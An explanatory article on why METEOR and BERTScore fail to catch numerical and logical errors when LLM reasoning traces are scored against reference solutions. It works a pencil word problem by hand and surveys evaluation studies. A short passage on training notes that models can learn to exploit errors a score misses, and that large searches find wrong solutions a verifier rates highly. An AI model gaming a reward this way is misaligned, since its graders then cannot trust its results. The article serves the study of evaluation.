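# Scoring LLM reasoning steps against reference solutions: why BERTScore and METEOR miss numerical and logical errors

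## What a score for reasoning has to tell apart

Large language models usually write out their reasoning when they solve a mathematics or logic problem, in a few sentences that each state a result or draw an inference, and then give an answer. Researchers who want to grade the reasoning as well as the answer often compare it with a solution they already trust, called the reference solution. Several of the metrics they use to score this comparison come from research on machine translation. METEOR, from 2005, aligns the words of the two texts. BERTScore, from 2019, compares vectors that a language model assigns to the words. Both give high scores to text that resembles the reference solution, but in mathematics resemblance is a poor guide to correctness. A solution can repeat the reference almost word for word and have a number wrong, or share hardly a phrase with it and be right.

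### Solutions, references and the uses of a score

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide a worked solution into three parts: the query (the question plus any evidence that comes with it), the reasoning trace, and the answer. The trace is made up of steps, and where one step ends is partly convention. A simple program splits the trace at sentence ends or blank lines, but models vary widely in how much they write between blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *ProcessBench*, so they had another language model redraw the paragraph breaks in 3,400 model-written solutions before experts checked them. Short arithmetic problems mostly avoid the difficulty, since one sentence usually holds one step.

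A reference solution is a step-by-step solution that the grader takes as correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a widely used set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with a solution in ordinary English that takes two to eight steps. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them. The reference solution goes from 8 dozen to 96 cookies to 6 cookies each. The solution writers had instructions to explain as much as possible in whatever style came naturally, so each reference reflects one person's wording and choice of steps. A reference can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain a serious error.

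People score reasoning to rank models, to find the step where a solution went wrong, or to reward a model in training. Ranking is the least demanding use, because only the average scores have to be in the right order. Errors on individual solutions may cancel out unless they all favor one model's style. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that most rankings use answer accuracy alone. Some benchmarks add a similarity score for the trace, such as *HOLogicBench* (2026), which uses BERTScore for higher-order logic.

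A tutor who wants to know where a student went wrong needs a verdict on each step, or at least the position of the first wrong one. A single score for the whole solution doesn't show where the error is. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* that the leading models of that year struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when given the reference solution.

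A score's flaws matter most in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many solutions, and the score determines which kind it will produce more of. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a whole solution (often by checking only its answer), from process reward models, which score every step. With either kind, the model can learn to exploit errors that the score misses. Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder form of this without further training. They sampled many solutions to each problem and had a trained verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, pick the best. Results improved up to about 400 samples and then got worse, apparently because a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

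### A problem about pencils

Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 5 boxes and gives away 18 pencils. How many are left? The reference solution reads: "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils. Giving away 18 pencils leaves 42 pencils."

Here are four candidate solutions, the sort of thing a model might write:

- A: "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 50 pencils. Giving away 18 pencils leaves 32 pencils."
- B: "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils. Giving away 18 pencils leaves 78 pencils."
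- C: "18 pencils fill 1.5 boxes, so 3.5 boxes are left. 3.5 × 12 = 42."
- D: "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 50 pencils. Giving away 18 pencils leaves 42 pencils."

Candidate A makes a multiplication error, but its later steps follow correctly from the wrong result. B multiplies correctly, then adds where it should subtract. C is entirely correct, but it counts in boxes and converts at the end, so it never calculates how many pencils Mia bought. D makes the same multiplication error as A but still arrives at 42.

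These are instances of more general kinds of error. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, read through explanations written by the language models of the time and sorted the faults into nine types. Some of the nine, such as bad grammar and repetition, make a solution unpleasant to read without making it wrong. Four kinds matter most for grading mathematics, if one merges a few of the original types:

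| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 50 pencils." |
| Wrong fact or quantity | "Mia buys 6 boxes." (The question gives 5.) |
| Contradiction or wrong inference | "Giving away 18 pencils leaves 78 pencils." |
| Missing step | "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils, so the answer is 60." (Nothing accounts for the 18.) |

These types of error overlap. One reader could class the 78 as an arithmetic error, and another as a misreading of "gives away". Zheng and colleagues told their annotators what counts as an error but did not ask them to name the type, because they thought annotators could not do so consistently. For most purposes, it matters more that a score drops when any of these errors is present than that it identifies which one.

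### Four properties that come apart

Asking whether a solution is good combines at least four questions: whether it resembles the reference, whether its final answer is right, whether each step is valid, and whether it is complete. A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps and contains no calculation error. A solution is complete if it includes everything a reader needs to get from the question to the answer. The pencil candidates show that the first three questions can have different answers.

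| Candidate | Resembles the reference | Final answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closely; two numbers differ | Wrong (32) | First invalid; second follows from it |
| B | Closely; one number differs | Wrong (78) | First valid; second invalid |
| C | Barely | Right | Both valid |
| D | Closely; one number differs | Right | First invalid; second does not follow from it |

C is the only sound solution of the four, and it looks the least like the reference. A similarity score compares two texts without checking either against the problem. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) makes this criticism of BERTScore in a more formal setting, arguing that it "confuses lexical proximity with logical validity". In the probability formulas that the paper examines, letters and brackets match closely regardless of their role in the formula.

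A final-answer check, which tests whether the last result equals the reference answer, does better. It rejects A and B and keeps C, but it also keeps D, and solutions like D are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of the solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8 percent on MATH (high-school competition problems), and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Those solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models reach correct answers through wrong steps less often, but in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) still counted 4 such false positives in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. (They had picked 32 questions on which a small model had been right only by unsound reasoning, so we shouldn't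 expect those rates on ordinary problems.) One of their examples is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is the correct value.

Two systems can get the same share of answers right with quite different reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct with one trained to imitate the human-written GSM8K solutions. Their answer error rates were close, at 23.5 and 22.3 percent. Among solutions with a correct answer, however, 19.8 percent of the first model's had at least one bad step, against 11.4 percent of the second's. Both figures have wide ranges because the raters often disagreed, but the direction is what one would expect, since a reward for answers doesn't penalize bad steps that still lead to a correct one. Mang and colleagues replaced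 that reward with one that grades the whole trace against a rubric for each problem, and the rate of one kind of unsound solution fell by 71 percent. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) takes a similar approach to proofs, training a verifier that judges the proof itself.

Uesato and colleagues give a practical reason to care about D even though its answer is right. Anyone with an answer key can filter out bad solutions that end in a wrong answer, but not those that end in the right one, and in a classroom these would teach students the wrong method. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these cases silent reasoning failures and opens with an example of two arithmetic errors that cancel out. D also contains two such errors, giving 5 × 12 as 50 and 50 − 18 as 42.

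Whether a step counts as valid can depend on what it is checked against. In A, "leaves 32 pencils" is false of Mia's pencils but follows correctly from the 50 in the sentence before. In D, "leaves 42 pencils" is true of Mia's pencils but does not follow from the 50. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by marking only the earliest error in each solution, because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. Uesato and colleagues label every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Both conventions are reasonable, and they agree about where A and D first go wrong, but their counts of wrong steps are not comparable.

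Completeness is the easiest of the four to forget because a missing step leaves no text to mark wrong. For example, a model might write only "42 pencils are left," which is correct but omits every step leading to the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that if you delete a step from a correct trace, the next step is still valid because a reader could in principle deduce it, but the trace no longer shows how that step was derived. How much a solution has to show is partly a matter of taste. They cite two annotation projects that disagreed over whether "a part of something is present in that something" is a necessary step.

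A gap may also mean that the model recalled the answer instead of deriving it, which is a worse problem than brevity. Mang and colleagues call it a "miracle step" when a muddled derivation suddenly produces the correct expression. They asked the same small model for answers without working and looked at its 64 likeliest attempts. On problems where it had written a miracle step, the correct answer was among the 64 in 83 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for other kinds of unsound solution. They suspect that the model had partly memorised those answers in training.

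### Scoring with and without a reference

Only some of these properties need a reference. Golovneva and colleagues call a score reference-based if it compares the candidate's chain of steps with the reference chain, and reference-free if it uses only the candidate's chain and the problem statement. Similarity to the reference is reference-based by definition, and a final-answer check needs only the reference's last number. Validity and completeness depend only on the candidate and the problem, so a sufficiently able grader could judge them without a reference. The 2026 score for silent failures attempts this by combining the credibility of each step, the support the trace gives to the answer, the agreement among resampled answers and the stability of the reasoning.

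Even expert graders like to have a reference solution. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions and explicitly told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. This use of the reference helps the grader understand the problem without penalizing C for taking another route. An overlap metric, which scores how closely the words of two texts or their embeddings match, treats the reference as a template and lowers C's score for every departure from it.

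### What machine translation took for granted

Overlap metrics were developed for machine translation, where human evaluation was expensive and could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their systems daily and wanted to know which changes helped. *BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with one or more human translations. The count costs almost nothing to repeat, gives the same result each time, and needs no bilingual grader once the reference translations exist. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) and *BERTScore* (Zhang et al., 2019) also compare output with references, but improve the matching. The same advantages make these metrics attractive to anyone who has thousands of model-written solutions to grade and a reference for each.

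That convenience had only a modest downside in translation, because BLEU only had to agree with human judges on average over a whole test set. Its inventors warned that its scores for single sentences would often disagree with human judgment. Banerjee and Lavie wanted METEOR to work sentence by sentence, but on Chinese-to-English data its correlation with human judgment was 0.964 across whole systems and 0.331 across individual sentences. A tutor looking for one student's mistake, or a training run that rewards one solution at a time, depends on individual scores, and these were weak even in translation, the task METEOR was designed for.

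Translation quality also varies by degree. The judges in these studies rated sentences from one to five, and one awkward word might lower a translation's rating by a fraction of a point. But one wrong number in a solution breaks the reasoning from that number on.

Both points rest on the assumption that the reference and a good output say the same thing, which was sensible for translation. Papineni and colleagues knew that good translations differ in wording, and they give the example of a Chinese sentence whose three human translations use "a guide to action", "the guiding principle" and "the practical guide". All three have the same meaning because the source sentence fixes it. Zhang and colleagues accordingly set out to measure semantic equivalence, and they tested BERTScore on translation and image captioning, where equivalence is roughly the right goal. A mathematics problem has a fixed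 answer, but correct solutions can reach it through different steps. "3.5 boxes are left" and "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils" are both true of Mia's pencils, but they state different facts, so neither is a paraphrase of the other, however good the embeddings.

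## How METEOR and BERTScore turn two solutions into a number

Both metrics refine n-gram overlap, an older method that counts the n-grams a candidate solution shares with the reference solution. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "leaves 42 pencils" contains three single words (unigrams), two bigrams and one trigram. Precision is the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

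Longer n-grams are stricter about word order. Candidate B, which ends in 78 pencils instead of 42, matches the reference on 14 of its 15 words (not counting punctuation) but only 12 of its 14 bigrams, because the wrong number appears in two bigrams. Candidate C, the correct solution that counts in boxes, shares one bigram with the reference ("18 pencils") and no trigrams.

ROUGE (Lin, 2004) is a family of measures that count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that an automatic summary shares with human-written ones. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, usually takes the precision for n-grams of one to four words, combines the four values in a geometric average and lowers the score of very short candidates. A geometric average is zero if any of its terms is zero, so plain BLEU gives C a score of 0 because C shares no trigram with the reference. Banerjee and Lavie listed this among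 the faults they wanted METEOR to fix, along with BLEU's neglect of recall.

### How METEOR aligns the words

METEOR begins by building an alignment, a set of links between words in the candidate and words in the reference. No word may have more than one link. By default the program makes three passes over the texts:

1. The exact pass links identical words.
2. The stem pass takes the words that are still free, strips their endings and links those with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
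3. The synonym pass links any remaining words that share a meaning in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms.

METEOR's synonym pass links two words if they share any sense, even one that neither text uses. Banerjee and Lavie call this a "poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm". Links between synonyms count as much in the final score as links between identical words.

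When a word is repeated, METEOR may have several ways to link it. The reference solution contains "pencils" four times and C contains it once, so there are four possible links. METEOR chooses the largest possible set of links and, if several sets are equally large, the one with the fewest crossings. If the two texts are written one above the other with a line drawn for each link, a crossing is a point where two lines intersect. C opens with "18 pencils". Linking its "pencils" to the one after 18 in the reference gives the whole alignment four crossings, while each of the other three choices gives five, so METEOR chooses the "pencils" after 18.

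### From the alignment to a score

Let m be the number of links. Precision P is m divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall R is m divided by the number of words in the reference. METEOR combines them as

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This is a harmonic mean with most of the weight on recall. If every word of a candidate matches but the candidate covers only half of the reference, then P = 1, R = 0.5 and Fmean is 0.526. If a candidate covers the whole reference but adds an equal number of unmatched words, then P = 0.5, R = 1 and Fmean is 0.909. METEOR therefore penalizes omissions much more than padding. When P and R are equal, Fmean equals P.

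Nothing so far depends on word order, apart from the choice between tied alignments. To bring it in, METEOR groups the linked words into chunks. A chunk is a run of linked words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both texts, and the program uses as few chunks as possible. The more the matches are scattered, the more chunks there are, and the score falls accordingly:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / m)³

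Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

If every linked word is its own chunk, the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 and halves the score. Because of the cube, the penalty shrinks quickly as the chunks get longer. It never reaches zero, so the reference solution scores 0.9999 against itself.

### The four pencil solutions under METEOR

The calculations below treat each solution as a single text, use only exact matches, and ignore case and punctuation. The signs × and = count as words. The reference solution and each of the four candidates have 15 words, so P and R are equal for each candidate.

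B reads "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils. Giving away 18 pencils leaves 78 pencils." Only 78 has no match in the reference.

- Links: m = 14, so P = R = 14/15 and Fmean = 0.9333.
- Chunks: the 13 words before 78 form one and the final "pencils" forms another, which makes 2.
- Penalty: 0.5 × (2/14)³ = 0.0015.
- Score: 0.9333 × (1 − 0.0015) = 0.932.

C reads "18 pencils fill 1.5 boxes, so 3.5 boxes are left. 3.5 × 12 = 42." Five of its words have a match: 18, "pencils", one of the two occurrences of "boxes", 12 and 42.

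- Links: m = 5, so P = R = 5/15 and Fmean = 0.3333.
- Chunks: "18 pencils" forms one, and "boxes", 12 and 42 are one each, which makes 4.
- Penalty: 0.5 × (4/5)³ = 0.256.
- Score: 0.3333 × (1 − 0.256) = 0.248.

A and D go the same way as B.

| Candidate | Links | Chunks | Fmean | Penalty | METEOR | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.006 | 0.861 | Wrong |
| B | 14 | 2 | 0.933 | 0.001 | 0.932 | Wrong |
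| C | 5 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.256 | 0.248 | Right |
| D | 14 | 2 | 0.933 | 0.001 | 0.932 | Right |

The only correct solution scores lowest, by a wide margin. B and D tie, although B ends in the wrong answer and D in the right one. D scores higher than A because its extra error brings its answer back to 42, matching the reference.

C still scores low under small changes to METEOR. It scores 0.251 if the program drops × and = as punctuation, and changing the constants in the formulas also makes little difference. In *Meteor*, Lavie and Agarwal (2007) replaced these constants with three adjustable parameters: α for the balance between precision and recall, β for the exponent in the penalty and γ for its maximum. The original METEOR corresponds to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. They searched for the values that agreed best with human ratings of English translations. For the sum of the two ratings they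 used, these were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28. On separate test data, the new values raised the correlation with the judges only from 0.570 to 0.578. With them, B and D score 0.881, A scores 0.795 and C scores 0.256, so the order is the same.

The choice of software can matter more. Many researchers use the METEOR implementation in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation tools, calls the same code in its own METEOR. Krishna's code, in *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, keeps the constants from 2005 but does not search for the fewest crossings. It works backwards through both texts and links each word to the last free match. In C, "pencils" then links to the final word of the reference, away from 18, and the five matches break into five chunks. When only exact matches count, C's score drops from 0.248 to 0.167. The other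 three candidates keep their scores.

METEOR packages can also give very different scores on real data. In *Meh-Tricks*, a student project at the University of Göttingen, Lübbers scored the same summaries of about 13,000 news articles with several packages. Most packages that call the official Java program gave an average near 0.22, while NLTK and Hugging Face gave 0.38. The official program used a later version of METEOR, with paraphrase matching and word weights, while NLTK used an early one. Readers often can't tell which version produced a published score. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of research papers, found that authors who used a ready-made library named it for only 34.2 percent of the metrics at one conference and 42.6 percent at another.

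### How BERTScore compares tokens

Synonym lists miss some paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed BERTScore to get such cases right by comparing the meanings of words in context, using vectors from a language model instead of a dictionary.

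The program first splits both texts into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and the tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar word into several familiar pieces. How it splits a number depends on the model. The default English model, RoBERTa-large, accepts at most 510 tokens of text, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their documentation that the software cuts off anything longer. A long chain of reasoning may therefore lose its end, where the answer usually appears.

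Next, the language model assigns every token in each text a contextual embedding, a vector that depends on both the token and the words around it. "Leaves" in "leaves 42 pencils" therefore gets a different vector from "leaves" in a sentence about trees. The model processes text in layers, and each layer produces its own set of vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested the layers on translations from 2016 that people had rated, and kept the one whose scores agreed best with the ratings. For RoBERTa-large, this was layer 17 of 24.

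The program then compares every reference token with every candidate token by cosine similarity. For two vectors x and y this is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The results form a matrix with a row for each reference token and a column for each candidate token.

BERTScore turns the matrix into a score by greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Several tokens can share the same match, whereas METEOR allows each word only one link. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal matching, which chooses all the pairs together, and found no consistent improvement.

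With s(i, j) for the similarity between reference token i and candidate token j, the formulas are:

- Recall: R = (1 / number of reference tokens) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)
- Precision: P = (1 / number of candidate tokens) × Σⱼ maxᵢ s(i, j)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall averages the highest value in each row, and precision averages the highest value in each column. F1 is their ordinary harmonic mean, without METEOR's extra weight on recall. BERTScore also has no separate penalty for word order, because the embeddings are supposed to encode it.

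### A matrix worked by hand

In this example, the reference is "leaves 42 pencils" and the candidate is "42 pencils are left". The similarities in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reference token | 42 | pencils | are | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 42 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| pencils | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so recall is 2.70 / 3 = 0.900. The highest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.80, so precision is 3.25 / 4 = 0.813. F1 is 0.854. Greedy matching pairs both "are" and "left" with "leaves", which METEOR would not allow. "Are" has no real counterpart in the reference, but it adds 0.55 to the precision total because greedy matching pairs every word with something.

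### Giving rare words more weight

The plain formulas count "of" as heavily as "42". As an option, BERTScore can weight each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for tokens that occur in few of the reference texts. If M is the number of references in the test set, then

idf(w) = −log(number of references that contain w / M)

A token that occurs in every reference has a weight of −log 1 = 0. Recall becomes the average of the rows' highest values, each weighted by the idf of its row's token. Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens.

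Suppose a test set has 100 reference solutions, of which 50 contain "leaves", 2 contain "42" and 5 contain "pencils". Using natural logarithms, the weights are 0.69, 3.91 and 3.00. Recall in the invented example rises from 0.900 to 0.936 because the worst match, "leaves", now has little weight.

Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting helped with translation only sometimes, and only a little, so they left it out of most of their experiments. It helped more with image captions. The software leaves it off by default, and its documentation warns that the weights become unreliable when there are few references. With only one reference, the formula above gives every token in it a weight of zero, so the weighted average is undefined.

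### Why raw scores crowd near the top

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values occupy only a narrow part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, by Zhang, Kishore and Wu, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A score of 0.9 is therefore not equivalent to a grade of 90 percent.

Greedy matching is partly responsible for the narrow range of scores. It keeps only the best value in each row or column, so a bad comparison never lowers a score if a better one is available. In the invented matrix, the average of all twelve similarities is 0.56, but recall is 0.90 and precision 0.81. The embeddings probably contribute too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry a model learns may narrow the range: if all its vectors point in roughly the same direction, even unrelated tokens have a high cosine. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for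 BERT Score* gives an example from a smaller model, where "hello world" and "goodnight moon" get an F1 of 0.74.

To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They pair up random sentences from a large collection of text, compute BERTScore for each pair and take the average as a baseline b, roughly the score of two texts that have nothing to do with each other. They then replace a raw recall R with

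(R − b) / (1 − b)

A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Precision and F1 have their own baselines. In an example from the software's documentation, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.831. On one set of German-to-English translations, rescaling lowered the average from 0.931 to 0.576.

Rescaling cannot change which of two solutions ranks higher, because it subtracts the same b from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, 1 − b. It multiplies the gap between them by 1 / (1 − b), which is about six when b = 0.831. Raw scores of 0.95 and 0.93 become 0.70 and 0.59, which makes the difference look larger but adds no information. A cutoff of 0.90 on the raw scale accepts the same solutions as a cutoff of about 0.41 on the rescaled one. Correlations with human ratings also stay the same.

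Comparing a raw BERTScore from one paper with a rescaled one from another can mislead. Rescaling is off by default, and baselines differ from model to model. For this reason, the software prints a code with each result that records the model, layer, use of idf, version and whether the score was rescaled. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish this code.

### Validation on translations and captions

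Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on English translations of 664 Arabic sentences by six translation systems and 920 Chinese sentences by seven. Each sentence had four reference translations, and two judges rated every output for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and fluency. For each system, Banerjee and Lavie calculated the sentence-level correlation between METEOR and the average rating, then averaged the correlations across systems. The result was 0.347 for Arabic and 0.331 for Chinese, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.347 means that METEOR accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the ratings.

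Some of the disagreement between METEOR and the judges came from differences between the judges themselves. After another group adjusted the ratings for these differences, the correlations rose to 0.403 and 0.365. The tests also showed how much parts of METEOR contributed. On the Arabic data, exact matching alone reached a correlation of 0.312, and adding stems and synonyms raised it to 0.347. The chunk penalty added only 0.007. Recall alone reached 0.334, so most of METEOR's agreement with the judges came from counting how many of the reference's words appeared in the translation.

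Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore in a much larger trial, using the outputs of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning. For single sentences translated into English from seven languages, they measured how often BERTScore ranked two translations in the same order as human judges did, on a scale from −1 to 1. BERTScore's F1 scored between 0.264 (from Chinese) and 0.550 (from German), and beat BLEU in every language. These results are respectable for the task, though BERTScore still put many pairs in the wrong order.

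On captions, BERTScore's agreement with human judgments depended heavily on the choice between precision, recall and F1. Zhang and colleagues compared each system's average score with the share of its captions that people considered at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. METEOR's was 0.606, higher than that of the F1 version of BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for translation. They advise users to consider the subject matter before picking a configuration.

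"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also tests the metrics on sentence pairs where small changes alter the meaning. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but are not paraphrases. Each metric's result is how often it scores a true paraphrase above a false one, and guessing would give 0.5. METEOR got 0.532 and BERTScore's F1 got 0.685. On ordinary question pairs, they were almost level at 0.755 and 0.761. The embeddings pick up some of what word matching misses, but BERTScore still ranked the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of the comparisons on the altered pairs.

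Neither study included solutions to problems, so nobody asked the judges whether a calculation was right or a conclusion followed.

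## Why a wrong number or a wrong inference costs so few points

Candidate B ends with 78 pencils instead of 42, but its METEOR score is still 0.932. This is largely because METEOR and BERTScore both average over all the words in a solution, so one wrong word can lower the score by little more than that word's share. The drop is usually smaller under BERTScore, because a wrong number still gets partial credit for resembling the right one.

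### One token's share

Take a candidate that copies a reference of n tokens but replaces one of them with a wrong number. METEOR links the other n − 1 words, so precision, recall and Fmean all equal (n − 1)/n. The wrong word also breaks the alignment into two chunks at most, which costs another 0.001 when n is 15 and even less in longer texts. The score is therefore about

1 − 1/n

For BERTScore, let c be the cosine similarity between the replaced token and its best match in the other text. Suppose that c is the same in both directions and that every other token matches its own copy perfectly. Precision and recall are then both (n − 1 + c)/n, which gives

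F1 = 1 − (1 − c)/n

The table uses two illustrative values of c.

| Tokens | METEOR | BERTScore, c = 0.6 | BERTScore, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.932 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The pencil solutions have 15 words, but solutions to harder problems can run to hundreds. In a 300-word solution, one wrong number lowers the METEOR score by about 0.003. A correct solution that replaces three of the reference's words loses about three times as much, unless METEOR matches the replacements as synonyms. An early mistake often changes the numbers after it, so a wrong solution may lose two or three words' shares of the score, as A does, but in a long text that is still very little.

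The formula for the BERTScore loss, (1 − c)/n, leaves out the effect of context. Changing 42 to 78 also shifts the vectors of "leaves" and "pencils", so they no longer match their copies perfectly and the real loss is larger. In *FinNuE*, a study of BERTScore on financial text (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" scores 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. The sentence has about eight tokens, so their losses add up to about 0.24. Even if the number accounted for all of that loss, its best match would have a cosine of about 0.76.

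In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) measured how much different translation errors lower a metric's score. They introduced one error at a time into sentences of roughly 15 to 25 words, then divided the drop in score by the drop for an empty translation. For BERTScore, this ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number, which is about one word's share of the sentence. It was 0.33 for lowercasing the whole sentence, probably because the embedding model is case-sensitive and several tokens change at once. Karpinska and colleagues class the wrong number as a critical error and the lowercasing as a minor one.

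In these tests, BERTScore ranked the original translation above the one with a critical error 98 percent of the time, and METEOR did so 83 percent of the time. But the two texts were otherwise identical, so even a tiny drop in score was enough to pass. In grading, the drop has to be larger than the combined effect of all the harmless differences in wording between a candidate and the reference.

In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested whether each metric scores a correct paraphrase of the reference above a near-copy with an error in it. In one example, the reference gives bilateral trade as more than $100 billion a year. The paraphrase writes the amount out in words, and the near-copy changes it to $814 billion. Across all the content errors they tested, such as wrong numbers, wrong names and negations, BERTScore gave the correct paraphrase the higher score only 60.9 percent of the time,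 where guessing would give 50.

### Why a wrong number still finds a good match

The loss also depends on c, which stays high for numbers for several reasons. One is that greedy matching searches the whole text. Suppose B had left out the subtraction and ended with "leaves 60 pencils". BERTScore can pair this 60 with the correct 60 in the reference's first sentence, so precision hardly falls. Recall falls somewhat more, because the candidate contains no 42 and the reference's 42 is paired with another number. METEOR allows each word only one link, so the second 60 stays unmatched and the score is again 0.932.

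Tokenization also makes the score depend on how a number is written. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of a sentence, in which revenue increased by 3.56%, 4% or 40%. BERTScore gave 0.964 to the pair with 3.56 and 4, but 0.976 to the pair with 4 and 40. The tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", while 4 and 40 are single tokens, so the sentences with 4 and 40 align more closely. Splitting can also hide errors. If a tokenizer breaks 12.84 into "12", "." and "84", a mistaken 12.48 still matches two of the three tokens.

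Huang and colleagues attribute the close match between 4 and 40 to their shared digit. This is doubtful, because the tokenizer has separate vocabulary entries for 4 and 40, and the model never receives the digits inside 40. The match more likely comes from how these models are trained. BERT and RoBERTa learn to predict hidden words from the surrounding text, and tokens that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors. Both 42 and 78 fit well in "leaves ___ pencils", so training does little to push their vectors apart.

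BERTScore can also rank a translation highly when it names the wrong day of the week or the wrong language. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues rank 560 translations from best to worst, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. A translation with "Tuesday" instead of "Monday" ranked 413th by human ratings and 135th by BERTScore. Another, in which job seekers lacked English instead of German, ranked 558th by human ratings and 131st by BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors".

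Occasionally a wrong number even raises the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches for damaging edits with little effect on BERTScore. At each step it tries deleting a word or replacing it with one that RoBERTa predicts as likely there or that has a similar embedding. One edit it found changed "seven" coworkers to "eight" and raised BERTScore by 0.28 percent. This can happen when a translation is not an exact copy of the reference, perhaps because the new word moves the vectors of the surrounding words slightly closer to those in the reference. But the program was searching for such cases, and the effect did not carry over when He and colleagues turned its edits into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset.

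The embeddings do contain some information about the size of numbers. For each sentence in their dataset, Huang and colleagues generated variants with a different number and checked whether BERTScore ranked the numerically closest variant above the farthest. It did so 92 percent of the time for random changes and 83 percent for changes made by rule, such as adding a decimal or changing the scale. When they compared pairs built from different sentences, the figures fell to 67 and 48 percent, where guessing would give 50. A version of BERT with extra training on financial text did about the same.

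The comparison across sentences resembles a grader applying one cutoff to many problems. The test is somewhat harsh, though, because Huang and colleagues ordered the pairs by absolute difference, which makes a change from 1,000 to 1,010 larger than one from 2 to 9. Passing it would also not make a metric suitable for mathematics, where 41 pencils is as wrong an answer as 78.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings capture numbers. Their dataset, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model gets the question right if its vector for the question is closer to its vector for the correct answer than to its vector for the wrong one. Thirteen embedding models had a mean accuracy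 of 0.54, against 0.50 for guessing. Encoder models, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa, averaged 0.51, and those built on large language models averaged 0.56. Accuracy varied with the number's format, from 0.62 for decimals such as 0.8 down to chance for four-digit integers.

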